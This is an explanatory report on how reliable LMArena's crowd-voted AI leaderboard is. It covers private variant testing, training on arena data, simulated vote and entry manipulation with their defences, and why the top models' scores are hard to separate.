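The more the variants differ in strength, the less the top variant's score falls when new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' second live test also suggests that variants can differ. They entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well on Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference.

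LMArena regards that part as harmless, saying that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". If voters prefer one version and the developer releases it, the public gets a model it likes better, and the score is accurate.

The defence works as long as voters like the qualities that make a model good. But voters favour longer answers and often miss errors, so a developer choosing among 27 variants by Arena score may pick the one with the longest answers. That variant would keep its whole advantage however many new votes were collected, because the new voters share the old ones' tastes. Style control can remove some of that advantage. Choosing among variants this way may also be unfair to other developers. A developer that enters a single version, chosen without the arena's help, can finish 36 points behind even if its models are just as good on average.

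Some inflation would remain even if every developer entered only one model, because whoever comes first in a noisy contest has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for 14 fixed benchmarks by repeatedly drawing subsets of the tasks and ranking the models again. It put the inflation of the top score at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, and at 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The study didn't cover arena votes, but every leaderboard has this bias, and a developer's choice of variants adds to it.

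### Training on what voters ask

Each private variant also provides data to its developer, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep all the prompts sent to that model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Developers also gain data when the arena shows their models more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of battles, compared with about 3% for the busiest models from Allen AI and Reka. Those daily peaks are probably too high. The researchers took them from the 5,800 scraped battles, or about 65 a day if spread evenly, so the daily figures are noisy, and luck inflates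 the highest of them as it does the best score among many variants.

LMArena answered that the extra battles went to the best models, regardless of who made them, and that open models had 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. These figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues count models whose makers publish only the weights separately from models whose makers also release the rest of the work. In the May 2025 version of their study, the two groups together received 38.6% of battles.

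A model yields no more data once the arena stops showing it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share that was inactive or retired was slightly higher among open-weight models (88%) than proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring models can also distort the scores. In one simulation, four models fought 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. When all four stayed in, the final order was A, B, D, C. When D left halfway, the order was B, A, C, D, because D's record came almost entirely from the first kind of task. The researchers made the models' abilities very uneven (B beat D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other), so the simulation shows that this distortion can occur, but not how large it is on the real site.

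#### The training experiment

To test how much arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of arena conversations in the training data (0%, 30% or 70%). General training data made up the rest. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU exam score |
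|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This is the source of the study's much-quoted "112%", since 49.9 is 112% more than 23.5. If human voters reacted as GPT-4o did, the gain would add about 200 points to the model's Arena score.

Nobody tested what would happen on the arena itself. LMArena objected that ArenaHard can't show this, because it has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But that figure is for ordinary models, and it might not hold for a model trained on prompts like ArenaHard's.

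It is also unclear how much of the gain is overfitting, meaning improvement that doesn't carry over to anything else. Singh and colleagues take the nearly unchanged MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and a model that had learned to answer ordinary people's requests more helpfully might not improve on it either. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps a model with arena prompts. Finding out whether the answers became better or only more pleasing would require testing the three copies on open-ended requests from outside the arena, with graders who check the content.

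Fresh prompts protect against tuning less than they seem to. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Even without repeats, a developer can see which subjects are popular and include more of them in its training data, or use a few real prompts as patterns for many artificial ones. Singh and colleagues think developers probably do this, but they have no direct evidence from inside the companies.

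### The rules in force now

In May 2025, LMArena rewrote its policy to say openly that every developer could test multiple variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to keep a public list of retired models.

The policy in force in late 2026 still lets developers test several variants under code names, within the limits of the system. Arena tests each variant until its score settles, unless the developer withdraws it first. It then gives the developer the results privately, along with conversation data to help improve its models. If the developer releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the variant has "enough" fresh votes. This rule now applies even if the developer tested only one variant before release, but Arena no longer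 specifies how many votes are enough.

A repeat of the Llama 4 episode would break several of Arena's rules. Arena lists only models that the public can use. It makes an exception for a model that people can already try on Arena itself, if the developer publicly commits to a general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the released version. In April 2026, Arena's rules still included a sentence allowing developers to choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) for their public entries. Arena has since removed that sentence.

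Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant it tested, without letting developers withdraw any, and by setting a firm public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena has done neither. It defends private testing as a way to open up a process that companies would otherwise run internally, so that users have a say in which models go forward. Users do get a say, but only the developer sees the result. A reader who finds a new model at the top can't tell whether it was the only version tested or the best of 30.

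In May 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its leaderboard from that July. Its current policy no longer includes that promise.

### Could a different test remove the incentive?

Rules about entries leave the reason for tuning untouched. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat that reason as a problem in game theory. In their model, each developer $i$ has a model of fixed underlying quality and chooses how much effort $e_i$ to spend on training for the test itself. Its payoff is

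$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward for its final rank and $c$ is the cost of the effort. The person running the test sees only the scores. Chen and colleagues ask whether the contest has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer could profit by changing its own.

Suppose two models would score 80 and 79 without special training. First place is worth 10 more than second, and each extra point of score costs 2. The weaker model's developer can take the lead by spending a little over 2, so it does. Its rival trains to get back in front, and they go on like this until the better model reaches 84. The weaker model's developer would then have to spend more than 10 to win a prize of 10, so it stops spending. But now the better model could win without any special training, so its developer stops too. The weaker one can then take the lead for a little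 over 2 again, so the contest never settles.

Chen and colleagues prove this in general. If the reward for overtaking the next model up exceeds the effort required at even one point in the ranking, no equilibrium exists. If the reward never exceeds the effort, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trains for the test and the ranking follows true quality. The first case is more likely when models are closely matched, because a small effort is then enough to change places. The proof covers only developers who choose a definite level of effort, not those who choose at random, and the researchers did not measure what a place on any real leaderboard is worth. Their conclusion that current benchmarks have no equilibrium therefore assumes that the prizes are large enough, which seems a safe assumption for the top places on a famous leaderboard.

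Arena data shows signs that developers are trying to catch up with one another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improved more in the categories where they trailed their competitors, though they kept some of their particular strengths. This pattern is consistent with a contest for rank, but it would also appear if weaknesses were easier to fix than strengths were to extend.

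Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called tune-before-test, in which whoever runs the test trains every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Models that developers have already drilled gain little from the extra practice, so the others catch up. Further drilling then brings very small gains, so a developer would need a lot of it to overtake a rival. An earlier study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), had proposed the same step because benchmarks ranked the same models in contradictory orders.

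To see how strong the effect might be, Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared practice, 18 extra training steps by one developer would have been enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken an estimated 384,668. The researchers got that figure by extending curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps, so it is best read as a sign that the number would be very large, not as a precise count.

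The method suits a test with right answers and a matching set of practice questions, but it would be awkward for an arena. Arena reaches many of the leading models only through their developers' servers, so those companies would have to let it retrain their models. Past votes are the obvious training material, but training on them would teach every model the length and flattery that voters already over-reward. Visitors would be ranking retrained models that nobody could use outside the arena. The theory also treats all training for the test as waste, but some training for an arena is useful. A developer that learns from voters to explain things more clearly has made its model better.

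Style control is the closest arenas come to this remedy, since it also makes one kind of tuning less rewarding. But it works only on features that Arena measures, and a developer with 27 variants and a few thousand votes on each can select for other features without knowing what they are.

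## How easily can votes, prompts or extra entries move a ranking?

A model can also rise in the ranking without being changed, if someone changes the votes, the prompts or the list of competitors. How far it can rise depends partly on the site's security and partly on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a battle between two models can affect the rank of a third.

### How a third model can decide who leads

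Suppose models A, B and C have met 100 times in each pairing, with these results:

| Pairing | Wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 45 to 55 |
| A against C | 70 to 30 |
| B against C | 65 to 35 |

B has 120 total wins, A has 115 and C has 65. The Bradley-Terry fit sets the models' strengths so that each model's expected wins equal its actual total. When every pair meets equally often, a stronger model always has more expected wins, so the fit ranks the models by total wins and puts B first.

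Suppose six of the people who voted for B over C had dishonestly voted for C. B would drop to 114 wins and A would lead with 115, even though none of the votes in A's battles changed.

Alternatively, every vote could be honest and someone could enter two exact copies of C. Each copy has 100 battles against A and 100 against B, which adds 70 wins for A and 65 for B. A now leads B by 255 wins to 250, although B still wins 55% of the battles between them.

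Voting theorists know this problem from the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. If 100 voters ranked A, B and C, the points would add up to the same kind of totals as the wins above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that when voters have different tastes, a Bradley-Terry fit in effect ranks by Borda count. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026) built on this result and expected arenas to share the Borda count's weaknesses. Those weaknesses have appeared in Kiribati, a Pacific island state that uses the method for some of its elections, where researchers have documented both tactical votes and tactical candidacies.

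The copies of C help A only because A loses to B but does better than B against C. If all honest votes fitted a single scale of strength, the stronger of two models would do better against every opponent, and copies of a third model could not reverse their order in the long run. Real votes don't fit a single scale, because voters want different things and models are good at different subjects.

### What simulated manipulation achieves

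Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, someone casts votes to raise a chosen model's ranking, including votes in battles between other models. In strategic prompting, someone submits prompts from an area where the chosen model does well, and can still vote honestly. In strategic nomination, someone enters copies of a model that the chosen model beats more reliably than its rivals do.

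| Method | What the simulation added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 battles in one language | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Each of these gains is for the model that rose furthest, and most models rose much less. In strategic nomination, the best available choice of copies raised a model by 2.7 places on average, though one rose from 19th to 4th. Only nine models rose more than ten places in the combined test. Strategic voting was more reliable, with 23 of the 55 models able to rise more than ten places. A fairly large share of the models could gain two or three places with less than 2% of the votes, about 2,000.

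Models ranked just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move up by strategic voting, because a small increase in score took them past several models at once.

The results for prompting are less certain. Fleisig and colleagues simulated it by finding the language in which each model ranked highest and adding copies of existing battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. But a language needed only 20 battles to qualify, and there were about 40 languages to choose from, so a model may have ranked highest in one partly by luck, and new votes in that language might not match the copied ones. Models also tended to rise further when their best language had fewer battles, as one would expect if luck played a part. The researchers still found gains of up to 14 places when they sorted prompts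 by broad traits such as creativity or mathematics, so the effect probably isn't confined to rare languages.

The mix of entrants also affects a ranking, even without cheating. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, ranked the rest again, and found that including a family could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Removing an equal number of battles at random explained some of these shifts, but not all.

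### How many votes would it take on the real site?

The number of votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, according to Fleisig and colleagues. On that basis, a gain that requires 2% of the votes would take about 185,000 of the 9.2 million on Arena's text leaderboard. Far fewer votes can move a new model, because its own record is short. After 10,000 battles against equally strong opponents, about 300 extra wins would raise its score by 10 points, however many votes the site has collected for other models.

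To cast those 300 votes, a manipulator would have to keep submitting prompts until the model had appeared 300 times. If it appears in one battle in a hundred, that takes about 30,000 prompts. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes and 206,000 prompts. Low-ranked models, which usually have fewer votes, were easier to move. The model in 129th place needed only 381 votes to rise four places.

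To do any of this, a manipulator must be able to tell which model wrote an answer. Blind voting does little to prevent that. In the same study, simple statistics on the words in an answer were enough to recognise a chosen model with over 95% accuracy for most models tested. A developer can recognise its own model even more easily, since it knows how the model was trained and may keep records of its answers.

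*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests a way around the shortage of useful battles. Its simulated manipulator votes in every battle, even those without the chosen model, and relies on the indirect effect in the three-model example. A few hundred votes were enough to raise some models' ranks. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places, compared with only one place when about 27,000 new votes followed the ordinary pattern.

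Votes can distort a ranking even if nobody intends it. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of a public set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, to simulate voters who click without reading. Two of the three models they followed moved by five places. When they instead gave 10% of the votes to one of the three, that model rose by at least four places, whichever one they chose. Nobody knows what share of real visitors vote carelessly. Ten per cent is a large share for one manipulator to control, though a new model that appears often gives them more chances to vote on it.

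### Copies of a developer's own model

A developer can also publicly list several copies of its own model and hope that one gets a lucky score, much as it can pick the best of many private variants. Hays and colleagues, who compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket, studied this in a setting that favours the arena, where all voters judge models on the same scale of strength and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

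If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies of its model, it has ten of the nineteen entries, which raises its chance to 53%. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps whenever a model has a real chance, but not a certainty, of leading a ranking its developer cares about.

In simulations that treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, a single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts, and for models whose scores were close to those of several others.

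More votes gradually remove this advantage. They don't remove A's advantage in the three-model example, because voters really do favour A over C more often than they favour B over C.

### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast method for finding the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

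In both of the removed votes, the second-placed version had unexpectedly lost to a small model, once to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and once to a model that ranked 45th. Such a defeat lowers a score nearly twice as much as a defeat by an equal, because the fitted scores made it so unlikely. A small sample doesn't explain the result, since this version had been in more battles than any other model in the set.

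Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other leaderboards:

| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

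MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, and experts judged the answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why its ranking was so much sturdier. But they also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer together, and MT-bench compares only six models. Their test can't separate the effect of better judges from the effect of having fewer models, whose scores may be further apart.

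A manipulator can't delete other people's votes, and choosing the right two to delete takes hindsight. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) therefore also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine battles changed the leader. These numbers may not be the minimums, since their search needed five deletions where Huang and colleagues needed two. On Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and MT-bench, they found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5% more battles. Changing votes at random barely affected the ranking.

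The two GPT-4 versions were close to a tie, so their order was never strong evidence that one was better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which counted a change only when the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Producing such a change took 13 times as many altered votes on average. Rankings are therefore much harder to change in an arena that reports near-ties as ties, though some of the datasets still failed the stricter test.

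### Has anyone done it, and who would want to?

Nearly all of these results come from simulations on old votes. The researchers deliberately avoided the live rankings, except in one small test on 13 October 2024, when Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to Chatbot Arena and got past its bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model. The test showed that a program could submit votes, but not that the votes counted, since the site also filters votes after receiving them.

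None of these studies documents a real attack on Arena. In January 2025, the platform said in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous forum user claimed to have moved the ranking with automated votes and won thousands of dollars betting on the result. LMArena replied that it had defences against such votes, and the claim remains unproven.

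Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, wrote that the maintainers of this robotics benchmark had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and had taken steps to protect it. The manipulation could have been something other than false votes.

Developers have the most obvious motive to move a ranking, but betting gives outsiders one too. Two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, take bets each month on which company or model will lead Arena's text ranking with style control switched off. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports $36.3 million in trading on Polymarket's contract in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Some markets are tiny, such as one on whether Meta's Muse Spark would lead on 23 May 2026, for which Struct's *Will Muse Spark have the best AI model on May 23 2026* lists a volume of $274.

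The settlement rules of prediction markets make small changes in the ranking valuable. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st and Polymarket checks it at noon, so a manipulator would need to hold the lead only for a moment. If models tie on rank, both markets use the Arena score to separate them, so a lead well within the margin of error can decide who gets paid. If Arena later removed the false votes, it would correct its ranking, but the bets might already have settled.

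More money is bet on which company leads the ranking than on which model leads it, and the leading company is harder to change. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the uncorrected ranking with 1,539 points, followed by two more Google models with 1,528 and 1,523. Kalshi's contracts name a single model, so swapping the top two would change their result, but less than $100,000 had changed hands on its October contracts. Polymarket's contract names a company, so another company's model would have to pass all three of Google's to change its result.

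Long odds could still make manipulating the ranking tempting. DeFi Rate put Anthropic's chance of winning Polymarket's November contract at 1.45%. A $1,000 bet at that price would have paid about $69,000 if Anthropic had won. But there may not have been enough sellers at that price, and a large order would have pushed it up, so we can't estimate the likely profit from the trading volume.

Betting may also have led people to manipulate a music chart. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a song that briefly topped a US Spotify chart while people on Kalshi were betting on the outcome. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams it considered artificial. Castle notes that there is no public proof of a link to the bets.

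### Defences

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, which came out of work with Chatbot Arena's developers, treats defence as a matter of raising the attacker's costs. Without any protection, the simulated attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it spent learning to recognise the chosen model. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, usage limits and checks for suspicious users, and was adding logins and further bot tests.

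Logins and prompt limits work best together. If each account could send 100 prompts, the 206,000 prompts in the Claude example would require 2,060 accounts, which the manipulator would have to create or buy. But people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. The site can also discard repeated prompts, which forces a manipulator to learn to recognise the model on each new prompt, at an extra cost the study estimated at about $2.20 per prompt.

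Anomaly detection compares a user's votes with the usual pattern. In simulations, it caught manipulators who voted at random in battles without their chosen model, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. The arena could catch more of them by publishing slightly altered scores, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

Unusual votes can also be honest. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and style. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time but still agreed very little. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would remove many careful voters.

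#### Changing the way votes become ranks

Other defences change the calculation. Nauru, another Pacific island state, uses a variant of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Tactical voting and candidacies seem to have been much less effective there than in Kiribati. Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea by giving wins by the model ranked $r$ a weight of

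$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\beta = 0.75$, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. This cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, and with the full correction ($\beta = 1$) it rose to 4.39. The method limits rare big jumps without preventing the common small ones.

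Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model could then receive a higher score than one its developer had placed above it. If a developer listed copy 1 above copy 2, copy 2 could never score higher than copy 1, so entering it would not give the developer a second chance at a high score. They proved that this removes nearly all the benefit of cloning once there are enough models and votes. But a developer may not know which of its models is best, so they also suggest ignoring its order wherever the votes clearly contradict it.

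This rule deals with luck, but it wouldn't stop the copies of C from helping A, because the arena would still include every copy when it fits the scores. A simpler defence is to refuse large numbers of similar models. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar, since developers have good reasons to list closely related models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 won Kalshi's contract in February 2026, and its "thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, won the next four.

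Strategic prompting is the hardest kind of manipulation to police because every vote may be honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts could then affect only the Hungarian part of the score. But if Hungarian counted as much as English, each Hungarian vote would carry far more weight, and a manipulator would need fewer of them. The arena would have to decide how much each kind of use should count, and it would face the same choice if many real Hungarian users suddenly arrived.

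## Can voters still tell the best models apart?

A few hundred false votes can change which model leads an arena only because the top scores are so close together. An arena whose top ten models beat one another about half the time may also be saturated, meaning that even honest votes no longer separate the best models.

### How close the top scores are

In the first week of September 2026, the ten highest text scores on Arena were within 15 points of each other, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507, and Claude Opus 4.6 was two points behind. Opus 4.6 had joined the leaderboard in February and led it in March with 1,502, according to the copy of the table on CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*. New models had raised the top score by 5 points in six months. The margins of error were about as large as the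 gaps between scores, and Fable 5's interval overlapped those of five of the nine models below it.

By 22 November the scores at the very top had spread out a little, and voters could evidently still recognise a new model they liked better. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527, which was 26 points above tenth place and 24 above Claude Opus 4.6, which had slipped to seventh with almost the same score as before (1,503). In September, new entries with about 3,000 votes had margins of error of 10 or 11 points. Even with a margin that wide, Carbon's lead over Opus 4.6 would hold, though its 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon might not.

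Further down, the table was as crowded as before. Six Anthropic models held ranks 5 to 10, all within 6 points of each other. Voters did not rate the two oldest, Opus 4.6 from February and Opus 4.7 from April, clearly below the company's autumn releases.

### How many votes a small gap needs

A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of decisive battles. To tell that from a tie, an arena has to measure the win rate to within 1.4 percentage points. After $n$ battles, the 95% margin on a win rate near one half is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. If $p$ is the share of battles the better model should win, its lead just clears the margin when

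$$n = \left(\frac{0.98}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of wins | Direct battles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 26 | 53.7% | 690 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

These figures are on the low side, because a real 10-point lead would still go undetected about half the time after 4,600 battles. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 9,500 battles.

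Two models seldom meet that often, so Arena mostly compares them through their results against others. Each then needs about 9,300 battles to reveal a 10-point gap, even if all their opponents are equally strong and have precisely known scores. Arena also gives extra weight to rare pairings, which raises the number further. In September, Claude Opus 5 had 35,174 votes and a margin of error of ±5 points, although the simple calculation gives less than 4. When two scores each have a margin of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7.

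Between 18 and 22 November, the vote count on Arena's text leaderboard grew by about 50,000, or 12,600 a day. At that rate, Arena would have needed about 37 days to find out which of two models one point apart was better, even if every vote had compared that pair. Five of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were one point or less, so votes can't establish the exact order of those models before their developers replace them.

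### The same models on other tests

Results on other leaderboards, including one that also uses votes, are evidence that the models differ more than the small gaps on the text leaderboard suggest.

| Leaderboard | Date (2026) | First | Tenth | Gap | Expected wins for first over tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all prompts | early September | 1,507 | 1,492 | 15 | 52% |
| Text, all prompts | 22 November | 1,527 | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
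| Text, coding prompts | early September | 1,552 | 1,533 | 19 | 53% |
| Text, software and IT | 22 November | 1,549 | 1,531 | 18 | 53% |
| Building web pages | early September | 1,797 | 1,625 | 172 | 73% |

It is fair to compare the gaps between models' scores on different leaderboards, because a gap of a given size predicts the same win rate on each. The scores themselves are not comparable, as IT之家 warns, because a 1,600 on one leaderboard is not the same as a 1,600 on another.

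The contrast also appears between two models in the top ten for both text and web pages in September. On the text leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 was 3 points ahead of its successor, Fable 5.1, at the latter's "max" setting. At building web pages, the same Fable 5.1 entry was 133 points ahead of Fable 5, enough to win about 68% of the time. Someone looking only at the text scores could not have predicted this gap.

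Tests without voters also rank this generation of models differently. Epoch AI's *Models*, a database that ranks models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, had six OpenAI and four Anthropic models in its top ten around September, and an OpenAI model released on 3 September was first. In November, OpenAI had no model in the top 15 of Arena's text leaderboard. The runner-up in the text arena, a February model, was not in Epoch's top ten, where every model dated from March 2026 or later. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 succeeds on about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Opus 5.5, but voters rated it 5 points lower than Opus 5.5.

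### What does a draw mean?

If most requests are easy, good models will all answer them well and voters will have little to choose between. Draws could be evidence of this. The Elo formula and similar rating methods treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong, but a draw could also mean that the question was easy.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, replayed three public sets of arena votes in the order they were cast. They predicted each result from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings. In a second run, they skipped the update whenever a battle ended in a draw. This slightly improved predictions under all four rating methods they tried, whereas it should have made them worse if draws carried information about the models' strength. With online Bradley-Terry, for example, correct predictions on Search Arena rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.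 Leaving out the same number of results at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

They then had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models can reach the same right answer. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less common, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of battles with the widest gap.

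Between 30% and 40% of the votes in these datasets were draws. Tang and colleagues seem to have counted both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as draws, since the two together make up about the same share of Arena's data from 2023 and 2024. But two poor answers to a hard question are different from two good answers to an easy one.

Draws also shrink the published gaps, because each model gets half a win. A model that wins 60% of decisive battles leads by 70 points if there are no draws, but by only 45 if draws make up 35% of battles. Ignoring draws would widen the gaps again, but it wouldn't make two close models easier to tell apart, because the margins of error would widen in the same proportion. Either way, the evidence about the models comes from the decisive votes. Arena gets more of these from the battles it now inserts into direct chats, where it counts only votes for one answer or the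 other.

### Harder prompts and expert users

Arena's main remedy for easy prompts has been to rank the models again on the hard ones. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) set out seven criteria, which a language model checks for each prompt:

- It asks for a specific output.
- It draws on knowledge of a particular field.
- It has several parts or levels of reasoning.
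- It calls for active problem-solving.
- It calls for some creativity.
- It needs a technically accurate answer.
- It has a real-world application.

Arena (2024) put a prompt in the hard category if it met at least six of the seven criteria. The category covered about 20% of prompts in May 2024 and about a third by November 2025. Unless the labelling changed, people were asking harder questions, which makes easy prompts a weaker explanation for the close scores among the top ten in 2026.

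In November 2025 the company added a stricter category, Arena Expert, with only 5.5% of prompts, chosen for specificity and depth of reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two kinds of score for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control on. The most striking pair is Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1:

| | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
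| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

Grok would win just over half the time on general prompts, but Opus would win about 65% of the time on expert prompts. LMArena picked this pair because the contrast is so large, and most models shifted far less. On expert prompts, the median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason before answering and a loss of 9 points for models that don't.

The Expert category shows sharper contrasts between models but has fewer votes. A model with 10,000 votes overall would have about 550 from expert prompts, and its margin of error would grow from about 7 points to about 29. A gap in the Expert ranking therefore has to be more than four times as wide as one in the overall ranking to separate two models as reliably. The gap between Opus and Grok easily met that standard, but a difference of 24 points between two models with so few votes could well be noise.

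LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Its comparison can't show this, because expert prompts are harder than general ones and the people writing them probably also know more. Difficulty and expertise tend to go together elsewhere too. Scale Labs, which sorted professionals' prompts by difficulty, rated 50.7% of legal professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, and 61.2% of medical professionals'. Separating the two effects would require showing the same pairs of answers to experts and ordinary voters.

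### Easy questions, poor judges or equally good answers?

The coding results in the table above are hard to explain by easy prompts alone. Software requests are often difficult and account for a third of all votes on the text leaderboard, yet the top ten models scored closer together on them than on prompts overall. When the task was building a web page, the spread among the top ten was nine times as wide as on coding prompts in chat.

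One likely reason is that voters can test a web page directly. They can open it, click the buttons and notice that the menu doesn't work. In a chat, they see a block of code and an explanation, and may vote without running anything. This fits the earlier finding on maths prompts, where voters made most of their mistakes on answers that were tedious to check. But building a working page is also a longer job than answering a typical chat question, which gives small differences in ability more chances to appear. The two leaderboards don't show how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the voter.

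For a large share of everyday requests, the models probably are about equally good. On Arena's November table, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1,481, so voters should prefer it to Gemini 4 Carbon about 43% of the time. It was priced at $0.76 per million tokens, against $8 for Carbon. The small gap in scores is useful to someone who wants help with emails and recipes, who can reasonably conclude that Carbon is not worth ten times as much. The scores still separate weak models from strong ones. Carbon should beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that scored 1,305, about 78% of the time.

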